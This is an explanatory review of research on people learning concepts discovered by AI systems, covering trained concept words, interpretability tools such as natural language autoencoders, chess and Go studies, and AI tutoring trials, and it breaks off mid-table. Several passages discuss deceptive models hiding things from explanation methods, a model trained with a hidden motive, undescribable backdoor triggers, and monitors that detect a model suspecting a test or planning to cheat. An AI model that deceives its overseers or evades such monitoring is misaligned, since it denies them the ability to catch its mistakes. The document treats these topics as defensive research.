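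How much a learner gets from a set of examples depends on the learner as well as the examples. The researchers also gave the models ten examples in the prompt, with no training. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model than Gemma, picked up the concepts quite well, but Gemma did far worse than it had with a trained word.

Another concept, "likely", comes closer to something only a machine has. An answer counted as likely if Gemini rated it more probable than a reference answer by a set margin. People can define this property but can't easily see it in a text. Gemma produced likely answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. The trained word had no such advantage for simple concepts. For short answers, examples worked 92% of the time and the trained word 74%.

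The new words could also be used together. When the researchers asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and likely, the trained words scored 0.48 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the examples.

In all these tests, people chose the concept first and then collected examples of it. To name a concept that nobody has, researchers would have to start with examples the machine picks out, such as the chess positions from AlphaZero. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues partly did this by training a word, good_M, for what a model itself treats as a good response.

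### The word "lack"

The plug-in test grew out of an informal experiment. The researchers had trained a new word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "absence", "no" and "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. For example, Gemma's tiramisu recipe became little more than three ingredients and the instruction to repeat.

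The word "lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which didn't have the new token, and cut its median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but reliably produces the behaviour in models.

A machine-only synonym can stand for a concept that people already have. People know what a short answer is, for example, and could memorise "lack" as a code word for it. But an overseer who took "lack" as an explanation would probably misunderstand the concept, even though the word did well in the plug-in test, so only a test on people can show whether they have understood.

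Some of the other synonyms may reflect the training more than the concept. The researchers started each new embedding from that of an existing word, using "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and its synonyms for flattery were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". Both lists look like synonyms of the starting word. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did close 25% of the gap for flattery, but researchers would need to repeat the training from several starting words to learn which synonyms belong to the concept.

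### Explaining a concept in conversation

A reader who misunderstands a written description gets no help from it. Agentic interpretability is meant to solve this by making the explanation a conversation, and Kim and colleagues give it three components. First, the model takes the initiative, for instance by clarifying something the user has not asked about. Second, the conversation runs over many turns, so the user can question an explanation and the model can revise it. Third, the model and the user each develop an understanding of the other. The model tracks what the user knows and has misunderstood, either implicitly through the conversation so far or in an explicit map of the user's knowledge, and the user gradually learns how the model works.

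Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no representation of its user has to guess what to explain. Guessing may work for a simple concept, but a difficult one would require a very lucky guess or a very long explanation.

Their imagined chess tutor is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it introduces an idea under the made-up name super_chess_37, designs puzzles around it and answers the player's questions. The name lets the player ask about an idea they only partly understand. This approach follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

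The tutor would have to describe its own concepts correctly, and Gemma's failure to describe its use of "like" suggests that it might not. A chess player can test the tutor's advice by playing more games, but an overseer who learns a mistaken account of a concept may have no similarly quick way to discover the mistake.

The approach relies on a cooperative model, so it may miss what a deceptive one hides. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could change a model's internal activity while it explains what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A model that lied would have to keep its explanation consistent with the effect of every change. The idea is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it. The method would also do little to expose an honest model that is wrong about itself.

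Conversations are harder to study than written descriptions because they differ from user to user. Kim and colleagues propose that the model end each conversation with a written summary that the user can check and others can criticise.

### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools translate a model's activity directly, so they depend less on what the model chooses to tell a user. The company Anthropic published one of the most ambitious in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn the activity at a single token into a few short paragraphs. They train the other, the reconstructor, to recover the activity from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises the average of

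‖h − R(z)‖²

- h is the original activity, a list of numbers.
- z is the verbalizer's text.
- R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from z.

They report the result as the share of the variance in the activity that the reconstruction explains. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the score would be 0.7.

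This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of what a language model might be processing when given a passage, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text.

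The tool has helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in its explanations well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt had given any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

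Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about broad themes were right more often than those about specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only statements about the input, because there is no similar record of a model's internal reasoning.

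They could still test some of those statements by experiment. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the explanation had evidently captured, if imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

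The method takes a lot of computation because it produces about 500 tokens of text for every token it examines. A simpler family of tools gives shorter readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. The new version gives less weight to groups of positions that produce poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but its readings are still tokens from the model's existing vocabulary, so it can't supply a new word.

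Anthropic used the autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety research that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from what they do write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, which often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The autoencoders seem better suited to such investigations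 than to constant monitoring. Anthropic called them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training when it published them, and its researchers try to confirm the findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

A monitor can be useful without teaching anyone a new concept. For example, an explanation may suggest that a model suspects it is being tested or is planning to cheat, but the overseer already understands both concepts. Most of the published successes of these tools involve familiar concepts like these.

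### What ordinary English leaves out

Even at a reconstruction score of 0.8, the text leaves a fifth of the variance in the activity unexplained. Some of that fifth may be detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens, some may come from the reconstructor's mistakes, and some could come from a concept with no English name. We can't tell from the score alone how much, if any, comes from such a concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers did not find that this limited their audits, but an audit that relied on words alone could easily miss such a trigger.

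Readability and accuracy can also conflict. During training, the writing got steadily worse while the reconstruction improved. When the researchers rewrote explanations to remove contradictions, the reconstruction score fell substantially, which they expected because the rewriting removed information. A tidy explanation may therefore be less complete than a confusing one.

The most misleading description of a concept may be one that sounds complete but isn't. The Korean word *jeong* is usually translated as "affection", but Hewitt and colleagues point out that *jeong* develops only over time and can include hate as well as love. An English speaker who reads "affection" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A tool trained on English summaries will likewise tend to describe a machine's concept with the nearest familiar phrase.

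Researchers could make some use of this weakness by looking for activity that the text repeatedly fails to reconstruct. They could collect the inputs that produce it, give the group a provisional name and test whether people can learn to recognise new cases. Many of these groups would probably be noise. People would have to learn the rest mostly from examples, as grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's unnamed concepts.

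## Teaching people concepts taken from AI systems

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied AlphaZero's unnamed concepts. Schut and colleagues recruited players this strong because they suspected that only top experts could learn something no human yet knew.

### The grandmaster experiment

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried about four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated.

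| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Published gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% before the lesson to about 47% after it, though the counts differ slightly between the two versions of the paper. Counts reconstructed from the percentages in Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint are 13 correct out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The journal version's counts, shown in the table, add up to 13 of 52 and 24 of 51. The published gain for the fourth grandmaster fits 7 out of 16, but 7 out of 15 would make it 9 points, so either the gain or the count is probably a mistake.

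That is a large improvement, but it was measured on very few puzzles. Treating each puzzle as an independent trial gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 percentage points for the overall gain. Schut and colleagues also found an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept across the 13 concepts, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and any set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern and adds up to 11 puzzles has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.3, but might not be if the changes varied more.

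The experiment had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts, such as learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group that studied equally strange AlphaZero moves from unrelated concepts would help to test this explanation. The experiment also had no delayed test, so nobody knows whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later.

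The test counts a move as correct if it matches AlphaZero's, so it measures how well the grandmasters predict AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human player, so in chess, agreeing with it is usually a good sign. But a player who had learned to repeat AlphaZero's mistakes would also score well, and someone overseeing an AI needs to catch its mistakes.

### One concept that seems to have been learned

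On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The concept seems to involve quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop where a black pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This gives Black a reason to advance the pawn, which weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for two pieces together worth six. According to Schut and colleagues, the sacrifice leaves White with the better position if the pawn has moved, but a lost one if it hasn't.

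In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king, an advance the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something that nobody can yet put into words. That may be enough for playing chess, but an overseer with this kind of knowledge would find it hard to explain an objection to a colleague.

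The drops in score on two of the concepts are harder to interpret. Possible reasons include harder puzzles, a concept that people can't easily learn, and overthinking. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising moves may reject an obvious one that is right. With only about four puzzles before and four after, one fewer correct answer could also be bad luck.

### Choosing the examples

With so few positions to learn from, a great deal depended on which ones the grandmasters saw. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, studied how a machine could choose examples that people find informative. They built on a model of human teaching by Shafto and colleagues, in which the teacher and the student each take account of the other:

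P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_student(c | e)^α

P_student(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) × P(c)

- e is an example and c is a concept.
- P_teacher(e | c) is the probability that the teacher picks example e to teach concept c.
- P_student(c | e) is the probability the student gives concept c after seeing e.
- P(c) is the probability the student gave it beforehand.
- α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative examples.
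- ∝ means "is proportional to".

An example is more informative when the student can assume that someone chose it to help. Suppose a student thinks a concept is equally likely to be "circles" or "red circles", and circles come in three colours. If examples arrive at random, a student who sees one red circle should give "circles" a probability of 25%, because only a third of circles are red. A helpful teacher with α = 1 who wanted to teach "circles" would show a red circle only one time in nine. A student who knows this should lower the 25% to 10%.

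Milli and colleagues point out that a teacher network and a student network trained together could come to represent "dog" with a picture of a giraffe, as long as both learned the same code. They therefore trained the student on random examples first, then froze it and trained a teacher to choose examples for it. The teacher's choices became much more like a person's. To teach the position of a hidden rectangle, it picked points close to opposite corners. To teach "red circles", it picked two pictures that shared only redness and roundness. Milli and colleagues also tested the examples on people and judged them effective for teaching, though the concepts were simple and already familiar.

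AlphaZero's puzzles are unlikely to contain a private code between teacher and student, because the student network in the teachability test had not trained together with a teacher. But Schut and colleagues chose puzzles that each fitted the concept; they did not choose the set to rule out other interpretations. Two nearly identical positions, one where the concept works and one where it fails, might have taught the grandmasters more.

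### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data than the grandmaster experiment, but the data are historical and don't come from a controlled trial. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. They couldn't measure progress by counting wins, because every win for one professional is a loss for another.

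The average quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AI, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

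Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had left the program's preferred sequence, where a memorised line would no longer apply, and found improvement there too.
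- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is unlike any earlier one, and quality had still risen.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole games, but players could still have memorised parts of games. Go players study standard sequences for a single corner and can use them even when the position as a whole is new. A player could also have memorised a good move that another program plays but KataGo ranks second. Such learning would still be useful, but narrower than understanding why the programs play as they do.

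### Seeing moves or seeing reasons

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020. AlphaGo had shown players only its moves, so they had to guess the reasons. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, also showed candidate moves, the chance of winning after each one, and a predicted continuation of the game. The gap between the players' moves and Leela Zero's barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory, but it narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release. The improvement was mostly in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

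Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service were a comparison group. They had little or no access to the programs, and their moves showed no clear improvement over the whole period. This makes it less likely that some general change in Go caused the other players' improvement. But the conscripts also had less time to study and could play in a tournament at most once a month, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI access from that of practice.

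Shin and colleagues conclude that players improved because they had access to the AI's reasoning. The essayist Karlsson notes that direct access to Leela Zero also made a huge amount of practice possible. Professionals could replay only the AlphaGo games that its developers had published, but they could have Leela Zero analyse any position immediately. The timing fits both explanations, and some of the improvement could also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo. To separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from that of extra practice, researchers would need to give some players the moves with reasons and others the same moves without them, while both groups practised equally.

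Leela Zero's "reasons" were also limited. The program gave a winning chance and a predicted line of play but didn't name the idea behind them, so the player still had to find the concept. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations too, so their experiment was closer to the second stage in Go than to the first. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that models can now explain their actions in English and suggests that this might speed up human learning. That seems plausible for ideas that English can express, but the Go records can't be used to test it.

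The measure may exaggerate how much players learned. The 2021 analysis used Leela Zero to judge moves, and the professionals had been studying that program, so copying any of its habits would count as an improvement. Later use of KataGo reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the two programs learned in similar ways.

### How much the game changed

Other studies of Go suggest that AI's influence was real but easy to overstate. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a burst of change in openings around 2018, but describes it as brief and modest by historical standards. Many more established moves disappeared in the mid-twentieth century. Players therefore improved their decisions without having to replace most of what they knew.

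Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different fights on the board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network and used KataGo to estimate how much a change in one would affect the others. When the links are strong, a player can't settle one area without disturbing several others. Professionals have sustained more of these entangled positions since AlphaGo.

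But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with earlier, weaker Go programs such as Crazy Stone, and the level peaked between 2016 and 2019. Programs may have influenced players before reaching superhuman strength, or professional play may already have been changing for other reasons. The study also found that human error rates climb through the late middle of the game as fights accumulate. Professionals now enter more complicated positions but still have difficulty handling them. Similarly, an overseer could learn to follow an AI's plan in outline but still miss errors in the details.

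### Telling male from female eyes

In chess and Go, the researchers used AI to judge the answers. With photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, answers can be checked more independently, against the patient's recorded sex. Networks can predict sex from these photographs, although doctors knew of no visible difference. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs that was right 86.5% of the time in internal tests and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

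In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of eyes, to find out what people could learn from it. They examined the pictures that interpretability tools produced from the network and wrote down hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ, which researchers can check directly on the photographs. People then learned to tell male from female eyes in the photographs. Before this, specialists had no known way to do so.

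This is one of the clearest cases of people learning to do something after a machine had shown it was possible. The learners had a description of what to look for and could check their answers against patient records.

The result is less informative about whether the learners understood the network, because a person may reach the right answer from one feature while the network relies on another. In the earlier study, the network was 85.4% accurate on the hospital photographs of healthy eyes but only 69.4% accurate on those of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Someone who had learned a real difference between male and female eyes might not have predicted this drop. To judge when to distrust the network, an overseer would need to know which features it uses.

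### Passing a machine's discovery on

Most overseers will learn a concept from another person rather than directly from the AI system, and the concept could be lost as people pass it on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people recruited online.

The participants moved through a network of 12 points, gaining or losing points with each step. They could see only the steps available from their current position. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on to reach steps worth 400. Over ten moves, this could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. Someone who always avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. People dislike losses, so the researchers expected few of them to find the better strategy. A simple learning program found it after about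 five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They then tried the same networks alone, and then solved new ones for the next generation to watch. Players passed on no written or spoken explanations.

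Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and it spread to four others. In every population that began with machines, people in the next generation learned it. Nine of these 15 populations kept it to the end, and six lost it. On average, they outscored the all-human populations by about 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 in the last. The estimates are uncertain enough that this decline could be partly chance, but the six losses show that a useful discovery can disappear within a few generations.

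Every network the learners solved was new to them, so they had not just memorised routes. When asked to describe their approach, 30% to 50% of the players in each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the all-human populations did, except in the one where someone had discovered the strategy.

This strategy spread through examples alone, while professional Go players had apparently learned little from AlphaGo's moves. One likely reason is that the network strategy, taking the early losses, can be stated in a short sentence. Pilot experiments support this explanation. People found the best strategy without machines when it was simple enough, but they could not learn it or pass it on when it required a long, exact series of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore think a machine's discovery lasts only if it is hard for people to find, easy enough to learn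 and visibly better than what they already do.

The participants learned to apply a familiar idea, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, in a new situation. The experiment shows that a machine can spread an idea people would rarely have tried, but not that people can pass on an idea they can't put into words.

### Expertise, feedback and a standard of truth

The people in these experiments ranged from online volunteers to world champions, so expertise is not always necessary. The volunteers learned a rule about taking losses in less than 15 minutes, but a beginner could hardly have understood why AlphaZero's bishop took a detour. The prior knowledge a learner needs probably depends on how many familiar ideas the new concept combines.

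Experience may also make it harder to learn from AI. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that younger Go professionals improved considerably more than older ones after a free program became available. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025). Older players may have had stronger habits to unlearn, but they may also have spent less time with the new software. The average improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, so players seem to have learned the easiest lessons early.

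Learners also need to find out whether a new idea works. In the network game, they saw their scores immediately, and 86.7% of them chose to learn from the best performer on offer. Brinkmann and colleagues found in a computer simulation that as rewards became noisier, learners had more trouble telling which strategy was better, and the good strategy often failed to spread or died out. Making the machines better at discovering strategies did not help if the learners couldn't recognise the value of those strategies.

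Feedback from the AI itself is fast but not independent. Leela Zero could show a player within seconds that a move was bad, and its record of winning games showed that its evaluations were reliable. The retinal learners could check their answers against patient records. An overseer often has no such outside check, and asking the AI whether the lesson was right would only produce the same judgment again. A learner could then become very good at agreeing with the AI without getting better at judging whether it is right.

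## Designing an AI tutor so that students learn

Leela Zero could assess any position a Go player set up, but it couldn't check what the player had understood. A tutor built on a language model can try to check this by asking a question and reading the reply, and then decide what to do next. Researchers have tested such tutors mainly on school mathematics and programming, where all the concepts are already in H.

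### What the tutor knows about the student

A language model starts with no knowledge of a particular student. Each time the student writes, the tutoring software sends the model a prompt with teaching instructions, the current problem, the conversation so far and any records the designers choose to include. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Khanmigo, the tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Khanmigo receives the question, the correct answer and the student's progress on that question. In mathematics, a second program checks the student's working by running the calculations. The tutor should withhold the final answer until the student has submitted an answer.

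Khan Academy tests changes to its tutor by using different versions in different conversations for a week or two. Its main measure is how often students who have used the tutor get the next question right without it. In one test, the tutor received the student's record on prerequisite skills, with instructions to review the weak ones and give a worked example. A student stuck on multiplying two-digit numbers then saw 23 × 14 broken into four easy multiplications before returning to the problem, while the usual tutor went straight to the first step. The change raised the rate of correct next answers by 2.7%, with a margin of error of 2.5%.

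Getting a tutor to withhold answers is difficult. Shortening the guidance that the checking program passed to the tutor made it give away answers 86% less often. But students also engaged less thoughtfully, apparently because those who didn't get the answer kept asking for it. Udeshi and colleagues report that students soon find new ways to get answers out of the tutor, so each improvement loses some of its effect.

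### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) reports the best-known test of withholding answers, which took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes received different kinds of help with mathematics over four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

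The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. A second had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also received the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not the answer. The table combines the average for the books-and-notes group with the differences estimated in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

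| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, an effect size of about −0.2. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its hints prevented the harm to exam scores. Its students scored almost the same on the exam as students who had practiced with their books. The 95% confidence interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from about −3 to +2 percentage points, so any benefit was small.

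Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch", letting it do the thinking they needed to practise. GPT Base also made mistakes, getting only 51% of the practice problems right when asked for the answer. These errors lowered practice scores, but students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the ones where it tended to reason wrongly. The crutch explanation is probably right, though GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much each difference protected students. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but that could tempt students to rely on it even more.

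The students misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. Asking overseers whether a lesson helped would therefore be a poor substitute for an unaided test.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also decide what the student practises. Most language models are trained to give good single replies. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the tutor keep a compact estimate of the student's state and plan over the whole conversation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) applies a similar idea to the order of problems and tests it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei.

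Their algorithm describes each student by three unknowns: initial skill, the highest skill they could reach in the module, and learning speed. It keeps many possible combinations of these, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every problem. Suppose it thinks a student is equally likely to be a fast or a slow learner. It expects fast learners to solve a certain problem within two serious attempts 60% of the time, and slow learners 20% of the time. If the student succeeds, the probability of a fast learner rises to

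(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of future problems, picks the one that should lead to the most skill, and assigns the first problem in that sequence. After the student finishes the problem, the algorithm plans again.

Older tutoring systems usually recorded only whether an answer was right. In programming, this gives little information about what a student knows, because a first attempt often fails due to a typing error. Chung and colleagues had a language model judge which attempts were serious and whether the student was asking the tutor for explanations or just for the answer.

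Every student had the same lessons and the same tutor, which avoided giving answers to students who hadn't made an effort. The algorithm chose problems for half of the students, and the other half followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. On a written exam without devices, students whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

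Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained only 0.008. Judging by the published p-values, a gap this large could fairly easily arise by chance. If the difference is real, a fixed sequence may suit the experienced students well enough.

Chung and colleagues suggest that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this was "not a perfect estimate". Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent about an hour on each module and the other group half an hour or less. In the researchers' analysis, this extra engagement accounts for essentially all of the gain. The algorithm seems to have kept students working on problems for longer, which is valuable, but the trial doesn't show that they learned more per hour.

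### Requiring mastery

Many learning programs make students answer several questions correctly before they can move on. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. The students practised mathematics for one class period on a platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly assigned whether each student had an AI tutor and whether they needed three correct answers in a row to move on. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after each mistake.

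The tutor's first hint was a question with two possible answers, one based on a common misconception, so the student still had to think. The hint button then disappeared until the student had tried two more questions. After a first mistake, the tutor went through the problem step by step. In an example from FutureEd's *From the Field*, it invited a student who had trouble with 8¼ ÷ 3¾ to choose a step to review.

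Among students without the tutor, the mastery rule led them to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. But on a test about a week later, students with the rule did no better than those without it. One reason may be that three correct answers in a row are weak evidence of understanding. A student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has about an even chance of getting three in a row somewhere in the first ten.

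The results were more promising when students had both the rule and the tutor. After a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right than students with the rule alone, although they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. In the delayed test, 40.2% of them correctly answered the question on the first practised exercise, compared with 37.0% of students with the rule alone. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised.

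This result is suggestive but not conclusive, since the p-value was 0.065 and the result comes from a single question. Three points is also small in absolute terms, though practice had added only about four points on that exercise. The tutor's extra explanations took up class time, so students who had the tutor reached less of the later material.

### Getting students to use the tutor

Even a well-designed AI tutor can't help students who don't use it. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials in which 355 elementary-school pupils were supposed to use an AI reading platform for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others had a human who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. Of the pupils working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below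 the 30 minutes the provider considers necessary for a benefit.

Human support added about one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. Pupils also read 71% and 80% more stories, but they had been reading so few that their reading scores did not improve. The support didn't clearly increase the share of pupils who ever used the platform, so it seems to have helped mainly by getting pupils who did use it to do more.

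Opening the tutor is also not enough. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who practised with Khanmigo during compulsory sessions. In the second year, 96% of them messaged it at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The students' gains were similar to those from the same platform without AI.

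Chung gave The Hechinger Report a likely reason: "Students usually don't know what they don't know." A tutor that waits for questions relies on students to notice their own confusion. NUMI's tutor stepped in unprompted after mistakes, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. Paid overseers would presumably open a tutor when their job required it, but they could also struggle to know what to ask, especially about a concept nobody around them knows.

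### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Professional programmers resemble the people who oversee AI more than schoolchildren do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks that introduced seven of Trio's concepts. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors, which people need to check AI-written code.

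Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper's own figure, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, implies a slightly smaller gap of about 15 percentage points. The effect is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance, so on average they learned less without clearly saving time.

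Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
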